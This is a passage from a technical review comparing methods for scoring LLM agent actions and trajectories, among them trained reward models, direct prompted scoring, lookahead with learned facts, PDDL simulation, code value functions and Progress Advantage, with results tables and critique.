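| Tools for changing data | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |

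Training helped even in new environments. The trained scorer raised the average score across the six new environments from 47.0 to 56.7, while the prompted scorer raised it to 49.8. The largest gains were in BabyAI, which Xia and colleagues consider similar to two of the training environments, and in the maze, which, judging by the scores, had only 25 test tasks. Both scorers made the agent worse in the PDDL puzzles. The prompted scorer was also an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, which is weak at direct scoring by current standards.

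Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, got a much less encouraging result with Precog-RM, a small network that also scores trajectories. A fixed text model first turns every action and every response from the environment into a list of numbers. The network then combines these into a single point for each attempt. To judge a new attempt, the program takes a few labelled attempts at the same task, finds the average point of the successes and that of the failures, and compares the distances d:

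P(success) = exp(−d_success) / (exp(−d_success) + exp(−d_failure))

An attempt that is 1.0 from the average success and 1.5 from the average failure scores 0.62. Gill and colleagues trained versions on different benchmarks and measured AUROC within each task.

| Tested on | Trained on it alone | Trained on one other benchmark | Trained on both others | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
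| BFCL (tool use) | 0.88 | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| AgentClinic (medical diagnosis) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

On a new benchmark, every trained version did worse than a network with random weights. Random weights work at all because the text model already places similar actions close together, and the labelled attempts show which ones tend to succeed. According to Gill and colleagues, training on other benchmarks overwrites some of that structure. The network may learn to ignore differences that didn't matter in customer service but do matter in a diagnosis. Switching to new agents hurt performance far less than switching to new benchmarks.

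### Does direct scoring fall as far?

The table gives the trained scorer's lead over a direct scorer on the same tasks, in percentage points. Raw accuracy alone can't show whether a trained scorer still works in an unfamiliar environment, because the new tasks may be harder or easier for every scorer. For AgentRM, the lead is based on average scores.

| Trained scorer | Direct scorer | Lead, familiar | Lead, unfamiliar |
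|---|---|---|---|
| SayCanPay, blocks in bowls | Flan-T5 likelihood | 0 | −76 |
| SayCanPay, BabyAI | Vicuna likelihood | +26 | +11 |
| Tool scorer, choice only | Untrained Qwen3-4B | +29 | −13 |
| Tool scorer, reinforcement learning | GPT-5 | +14 | −6 |
| Web-Shepherd | GPT-5 | +11 | −34 |
| WebArbiter | GPT-5 | +27 | +2 |
| AgentRM | Llama-3-8B | +12 | +7 |

The trained scores' lead over direct scoring shrank in every comparison, by between 5 and 76 points. Direct scoring can also fail when the environment changes. Vicuna's likelihood alone solved 62 familiar BabyAI tasks but only 1 changed one, and the trained scores kept a lead there only because both methods had collapsed. On the block task, direct scoring hardly changed, and the lead shrank because the trained scores got worse.

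The GPT-5 rows are the most relevant to choosing a method today. They suggest that a good small estimator can roughly match a large prompted model in a new environment, but a poor one does much worse. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so a current model would probably shift the results further in favour of direct scoring.

### What improves transfer

The most detailed evidence comes from versions of WebArbiter with parts of the training left out. The last column combines the three new environments, weighting each decision equally.

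| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Mind2Web | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 40.2% |
| Supervised, choice only | 60.9% | 53.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 36.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, with principles | 88.0% | 49.1% |
| Written reasoning without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 42.9% |
| Written reasoning with principles, 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 58.7% |
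| The same, then reinforcement learning (WebArbiter) | 89.5% | 69.5% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised scores on Mind2Web by 47 points and lowered them elsewhere by three or four. The opposite happened with new tools, so reinforcement learning can't be what makes an estimator transfer. It seems to strengthen whatever way of judging the model already has. After training on explicit principles, it improved results everywhere. Without that training, it mostly improved results on Mind2Web. If the tool estimator was trained on supervised reasoning before reinforcement learning, the two studies would largely agree.

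Written reasoning by itself wasn't enough either. The version that reasoned without principles was the best on Mind2Web but only slightly better than the untrained model in new environments. Anyone who picked an estimator by its accuracy on familiar data would have chosen that version. Zhang and colleagues think that free-form reasoning tends to justify whichever action looks plausible, while criteria drawn from the task and the current page make the model check whether the action makes progress. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. A few AssistantBench figures, such as 33.6%, can't come from a single pass over 30 decisions, though AssistantBench has little weight in the combined column.

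Larger base models help trained estimators in new environments. WebArbiter's accuracy there was 55% with 3 billion parameters, 58% with 4 billion, 70% with 7 billion and 67% with 8 billion. The newer Qwen3 family had no clear advantage over Qwen2.5 at similar sizes. Direct scorers also benefit from size. On GTA and ToolTalk, untrained Qwen3 models scored 50% with 1.7 billion parameters and 77% with 14 billion. The two systems that did worst against an untrained alternative, SayCanPay on blocks and Precog-RM, both used very small trained networks with little general knowledge.

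The kind of label used in training may matter too. Xia and colleagues trained a second reward model on the final results of attempts, with a ratio of probabilities before and after training as its score. In the six new environments, this model raised the average by 2.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the model trained on values from tree search.

The evidence that more varied training environments help is weak. Training Precog-RM on two benchmarks and testing it on a third was barely better than training it on only the more useful of the two, and slightly worse when the third was BFCL. Three benchmarks are too few to rule out a benefit from dozens. AgentRM was trained on three quite different environments and did transfer, but a reward model trained on only one of them usually helped in the others too, so variety may not have been the reason.

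Training on data from the new environment is more dependable. A single Precog-RM trained on all three benchmarks did almost as well on each as a model trained only on that benchmark. For cases where real attempts are hard to collect, Li and colleagues tried inserting wrong actions into correct solutions from the new benchmarks. This improved their choice-only and reinforcement-learning estimators by more than 22% in relative terms on GTA. On ToolTalk, the choice-only estimator got slightly worse and the reinforcement-learning one barely improved, so inserted mistakes can't always replace the ones agents really make.

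## Can a direct scorer be given the knowledge it lacks?

A language model can be given knowledge it lacks, such as the rule that a full hand can't lift a box, without training a critic. The model can read the rule in a manual, infer it from a failed attempt, or get it from a simulator that applies it. Researchers have tried versions of all three methods, which differ in how much access to the environment they need and which of the scorer's errors they correct.

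### Imagined outcomes

A model sometimes has information about an action's effects that it doesn't use when it rates a plan. One remedy is to have it predict each action's result, then score the prediction. Reasoning via Planning (RAP), a 2023 system, does this in a tree search where the same language model proposes actions, predicts the state after each one and rates it. In WebDreamer, which applies the method to websites, GPT-4o takes the current page and a candidate action, describes the page likely to follow, and scores a short simulated sequence of such steps.

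In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues report that briefly describing what would change on the page works about as well for scoring as predicting the page's full code. This holds only for short sequences, because the descriptions lose accuracy fastest as sequences get longer. In one test they cite, language models scored above 75% at identifying the next state but rarely above 65% when the test covered a whole procedure.

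Predicting the result should help a model that knows the carrying rule but fails to apply it, though not one that never learned the rule. An almost correct prediction can also mislead the scorer, for example if it matches the real shop page but omits the product the user wants.

Written material can fill some of these gaps. R-WoM, one system in the survey, retrieves tutorials and has the model simulate several steps with the text in its prompt. On desktop computer tasks, this remained useful for up to three steps. Another system briefly explores a new environment, writes down causal rules, and adds them to every later prompt. According to the survey, this recovers much of the benefit of fine-tuning. A third, WorldMind, records rules from failed predictions. One example is that an agent must hold a knife before slicing, which is the same kind of rule as the one about carrying.

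### Facts from earlier attempts

*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) combines imagined outcomes with notes from experience. After each attempt, a language model reads the trajectory and writes short facts meant to improve its predictions, such as "(1,0) is a hole". The program then replays the attempt with each candidate fact in the prompt and keeps the fact only if the model's prediction error falls.

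At the next decision, the model proposes up to four actions, predicts the reward and observation after each, and repeats this up to three steps ahead. It then estimates the value of the last imagined states. All of these prompts include the facts. The program chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(o, a) = r′ − λ + γV(o′)

where o is the current observation, r′ and o′ are the predicted reward and next observation, λ is a small penalty per step, and γ is the discount.

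Holt and colleagues motivate the design with a standard bound on how much reward an agent can lose by planning with an imperfect model:

loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + p + Cδ/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the error from describing the environment by a limited set of facts, p is the planner's own error, δ is the error in predicting one step, and C is a constant. The last term is 100 times Cδ when γ = 0.9 and 400 times Cδ when γ = 0.95, so small prediction errors can have a large effect when distant rewards matter. They did not measure these quantities, so the bound gives a reason why facts might help but no estimate of how much.

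One test was a text version of Frozen Lake, a grid with hidden holes that end the attempt. On one grid, the agent fell into holes in its first four attempts, recorded where they were, and reached the goal on its fifth in the minimum six steps. ReAct, an agent that reasons before each action but keeps no notes between attempts, failed 83 times and often fell into the same holes.

The table gives the total reward over a fixed number of steps, with as many attempts as fit within those steps. The last column gives the share of the 134 ALFWorld tasks that the agent solved.

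| Agent | Frozen Lake | Crafting game | ALFWorld, reward | ALFWorld, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and lookahead | 31.8 | 150.3 | 10.4 | 91.8% |
| Facts only | 20.2 | 149.7 | 8.5 | 98.5% |
| ReAct | −265.2 | 92.0 | 5.0 | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from the facts. On Frozen Lake, the further gain from lookahead is well within the margin of error. Lookahead alone did not make up for missing facts. In a separate comparison on the same game, Tree of Thoughts searches one to five steps deep scored between −51 and −62, worse than the −32 scored by random moves.

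The ALFWorld columns rank the two agents in opposite order because the reward roughly counts how often an agent completes a task. The agent with facts and lookahead completed tasks faster and therefore more often, but it never solved about 11 of the 134 tasks. ReAct was slower but solved them all, so it would be better for someone who needs each task done only once.

Facts can correct both wrong predictions and impossible actions, but usually only after the agent has made the mistake. A fact about a hole doesn't help on the next grid, unlike a general rule such as the one about carrying. The filter can also let errors through. Holt and colleagues show that checking facts against the recorded outcome rejects false ones like "(0,2) is safe", but they describe this check as stronger than the filter the agent used.

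### Scoring the progress made by each step

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, leave the model's knowledge alone and change what they ask it. A model that rates its overall situation tends to rate it too highly, so they ask how much the last action helped. Their system, Budget-Aware Value Tree Search, answers questions that take several Wikipedia searches. The same language model proposes each search and then, with the results in view, rates its contribution Δ with a whole number from −4 to 4. The new value is

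V(new) = V(old) + Δ

which starts at 1 and stays between 1 and 10. The prompt asks for −1 or lower when a search adds nothing meaningful. If the value reaches 8, the model answers the question. If the last search did not raise the value, the model tries a different approach.

The program randomly chooses which branch to extend, with probability proportional to V^(1/r), where V is the branch's value and r is the share of the budget left. If two branches have values of 6 and 3, the program picks the better one 67% of the time with the full budget left. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4 and the program picks the better one 94% of the time.

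Using the tree search with at most five searches per question, GPT-OSS-20B gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time on average across four sets of questions. A majority vote over independent attempts got 19.4% with the same budget and 33.4% with four times that budget. With Qwen3-30B, the tree search got 38.6% on the smaller budget, compared with 29.3% for voting on the larger one.

In an ablation with ten searches, voting got 26.8% and a tree search that picked branches at random got 21.5%. Adding the scores raised the tree search to 30.9%, and adding the budget rule raised it to 38.8%. But Li and colleagues never compare relative scores with absolute ones, so the results don't show that asking about progress reduces overconfidence.

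The effects will probably be mixed. If the model inflates its rating of every situation by the same amount, the inflation cancels in the difference between two situations. But if it overrates each action's contribution by half a point, the errors add up to two points after four steps, which favours long branches and can make the model answer too early.

The scorer also rates each search after seeing its results, so the method doesn't help predict what an action will do. This matters little for a search that costs half a cent, but it would matter for a purchase.

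### Step-by-step simulation

With an exact simulator, a model doesn't have to predict the results of its actions. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 102 Blocksworld problems of increasing difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the PDDL rules and had up to 180 seconds per problem. In the direct version, the model wrote a complete plan and a program checked it. If the plan failed, the model started again without any explanation of the failure. In the step-by-step version, the model carried out one action at a time in a simulator and received the resulting state. It could also request a list of possible actions and start over if it judged that it was making no progress.

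The direct version solved 65 problems, the step-by-step version 68, and a conventional planning program 87. The three-problem difference between the direct and step-by-step versions could easily be chance, since each method had one run per problem. Each solution took 5.7 times as many tokens with the simulator.

Göbel and colleagues attribute the modest gain to the kind of feedback the model receives. The simulator confirms that an action is legal and shows the new state, but the model has to judge whether it is closer to the goal. A coding agent, by contrast, gets test failures that point to what is wrong. On six problems, Claude stopped early because it decided that no solution existed, but the direct version solved four of them.

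This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier finding that models apply rules better than they judge which states are reachable. But the experiment didn't test it by adding a measure of progress. The comparison understates the value of exact rules, because the direct version also had a perfect checker and could keep trying until a plan passed. The direct version made a median of 15 attempts on the problems it failed to solve. The step-by-step version may simply have been too slow for the time limit, which it hit on 28 problems.

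### Value functions written as code

A program can supply the missing measure of progress. In *How Can LLM Guide RL?* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes Python functions that list the conditions for each type of task and return the share of them that the current state meets. For "clean a cloth and put it on the countertop", these conditions might include holding a cloth and having cleaned it. A person reviews the code once, because the conditions have the same structure for every object.

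The agent then tries short sequences of actions in copies of the environment and chooses the one with the highest

score = V(s′) + λ × Σ π(a | s)

where V(s′) is the function's value for the final state, π is the language model's probability for each action, and λ is a weight. If the program looks two steps ahead and considers three actions at each step, it compares nine sequences.

With GPT-3, this method solved 97.0% of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. Reflexion, an agent that writes itself advice after failures, solved 92.5%, and ReAct solved 61.9%. In Blocksworld, with the small model Vicuna-13B, the method solved more problems than RAP with fewer samples. These experiments don't isolate the benefit of the code, because Zhang and colleagues did not run the same search with the language model's own ratings.

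The function gives the same state the same score every time, and the copies of the environment show what each action does. The remaining risk is that the list of conditions is poor. If the function for the locked-door task gives equal credit for holding the key, unlocking the door and holding the box, then putting the key down lowers the score, even though it is the right step. A careful reviewer who knows the carrying rule might notice this, but one who doesn't know the rule would not.

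Some goals are also hard to break into conditions. For database queries and terminal commands, Zhang and colleagues had the language model continue from each state to the end of the task and used the resulting reward as that state's value. With GPT-3.5, this solved 70.6% of the database tasks, compared with 58.7% for ReAct, and averaging two continuations raised the success rate to 73.9%. Repeated continuations can also be used to label a critic's training data, but here the agent must run them every time it makes a decision.

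### Correcting estimates with simulator data

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAPL*, come closer to training a critic. Their system controls a car in a driving simulator. For each possible action, such as accelerating or turning left, GPT-4.1-nano estimates the reward, crash risk, energy use and comfort over the next several steps. A small network called the grounder learns to predict the same four numbers from up to 24,000 simulator samples, which a randomly acting driver collects. A second small network, the distiller, then learns to turn the language model's four estimates into the overall score that the grounder's estimates would give:

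loss = (D(language model's estimates) − U(grounder's estimates))²

D is the distiller, and U combines the four numbers into a score, with a weight of −20 on crash risk. If the language model estimates the risk at 5% and the grounder estimates it at 30%, the difference changes the score by 5 points. The scores are used as part of the reward for training a driving policy, not to choose between plans directly.

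The policy crashed in 2.2% of highway episodes and 5.2% of intersection episodes, compared with 3.1% and 5.8% for the best alternative. Across four kinds of road, the car's average distance from the target path rose from 7.4 to 10.4 without the simulator-trained estimates and to 9.1 without the language model. Both therefore helped, but the simulator data helped more. Cui and colleagues also report a higher total reward, but the reward includes the system's own estimates, so the crash rate is better evidence.

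The distiller's only input is the language model's four estimates. It can learn that the model generally understates crash risk. But if the model gives the same four estimates for a safe action and a dangerous one, the distiller must give both the same score. Only the grounder can tell them apart, and it stops learning before the policy starts training. Cui and colleagues note that the grounder may become less accurate as the policy reaches situations that the random driver rarely reached.

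### Progress Advantage

Progress Advantage is the name that Oh and colleagues give to their score, which compares a model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning of language models usually rewards success while penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier version. If training finds the best possible balance, the two versions are related by

π_later(a | s) = π_earlier(a | s) × exp(A(s, a)/β)

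where A is the advantage of action a in state s and β is the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms gives the score:

A(s, a) = β × log(π_later(a | s) / π_earlier(a | s))

This score is a by-product of training the model to act. It therefore differs from direct scoring, where the model is asked to judge a plan, and from the output of a separately trained critic. Outcomes shaped the score, but only outcomes from the environments the developers used. If none of those environments had anything like the carrying rule, there was no reason to expect training to make the impossible plan less likely.

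Oh and colleagues tested how much the choice of earlier version matters by training their own small model on puzzles. For each of 64 starting positions in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, they drew 128 attempts and kept the one with the highest score. With the true earlier version, the chosen attempt succeeded from every position. With an even earlier version as a stand-in, the success rate was only 4.1 percentage points above random choice. Most developers don't release the intermediate versions of their models, so outside users will often have only a stand-in.

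The same method was far from perfect on a version of Frozen Lake where moves go as intended only 80% of the time. If an action always has the same result, the scores along an attempt add up to its total reward minus the value of the starting state. That value is the same for every attempt at the task, so the sum ranks attempts correctly by reward. If results are partly random, the sum reflects the quality of the agent's choices but leaves out its luck, which may explain the method's errors on this version.

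Direct scoring sometimes did better than Progress Advantage. In simulated retail customer service, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a direct scorer was better at telling successful attempts from failures for three of four agents, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 compared with 0.68 to 0.72. In simulated airline service, Progress Advantage did better for three of the four, but that test had only 50 tasks. Both tests pooled attempts at different tasks, so easy tasks may have inflated the figures.

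### What each method costs

| Method | Model calls | Environment access | Data and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined outcomes | One prediction per candidate and step, plus scoring | None before acting | None, or tutorials |
| Facts and lookahead | Up to 169 per decision | Repeated attempts at the same task | The agent's own past attempts |
| Relative scoring | One extra per action | Carries out every action it scores | None |
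| Step-by-step simulation | 5.7 times the tokens per solution | Exact simulator | Complete written rules |
| Value function as code | Several to propose actions, none for the function | Copies that can try actions | Goal conditions and one human review |
| GAPL | One per decision | Simulator for training | Up to 24,000 samples |
| Progress Advantage | No judging calls, but both versions process each attempt | None beyond the attempts it scores | Both versions' token probabilities |

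The figure of 169 is for three steps of lookahead with four actions at each step, and it falls when the program can reuse earlier answers. On ALFWorld, the agent with facts and lookahead used 23 times as many tokens as ReAct, while the agent with facts alone used about twice as many. The agent with facts alone also solved more tasks, so lookahead is hard to justify there unless speed in the environment matters more than the cost of the model.

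Cui and colleagues count one call per decision for GAPL, but they also describe averaging three answers for each situation, so the actual number of calls may be higher. The model is a small part of the cost of relative scoring. Li and colleagues estimate that a question with five searches costs at most 2.6 cents, including 2.5 cents for the searches.
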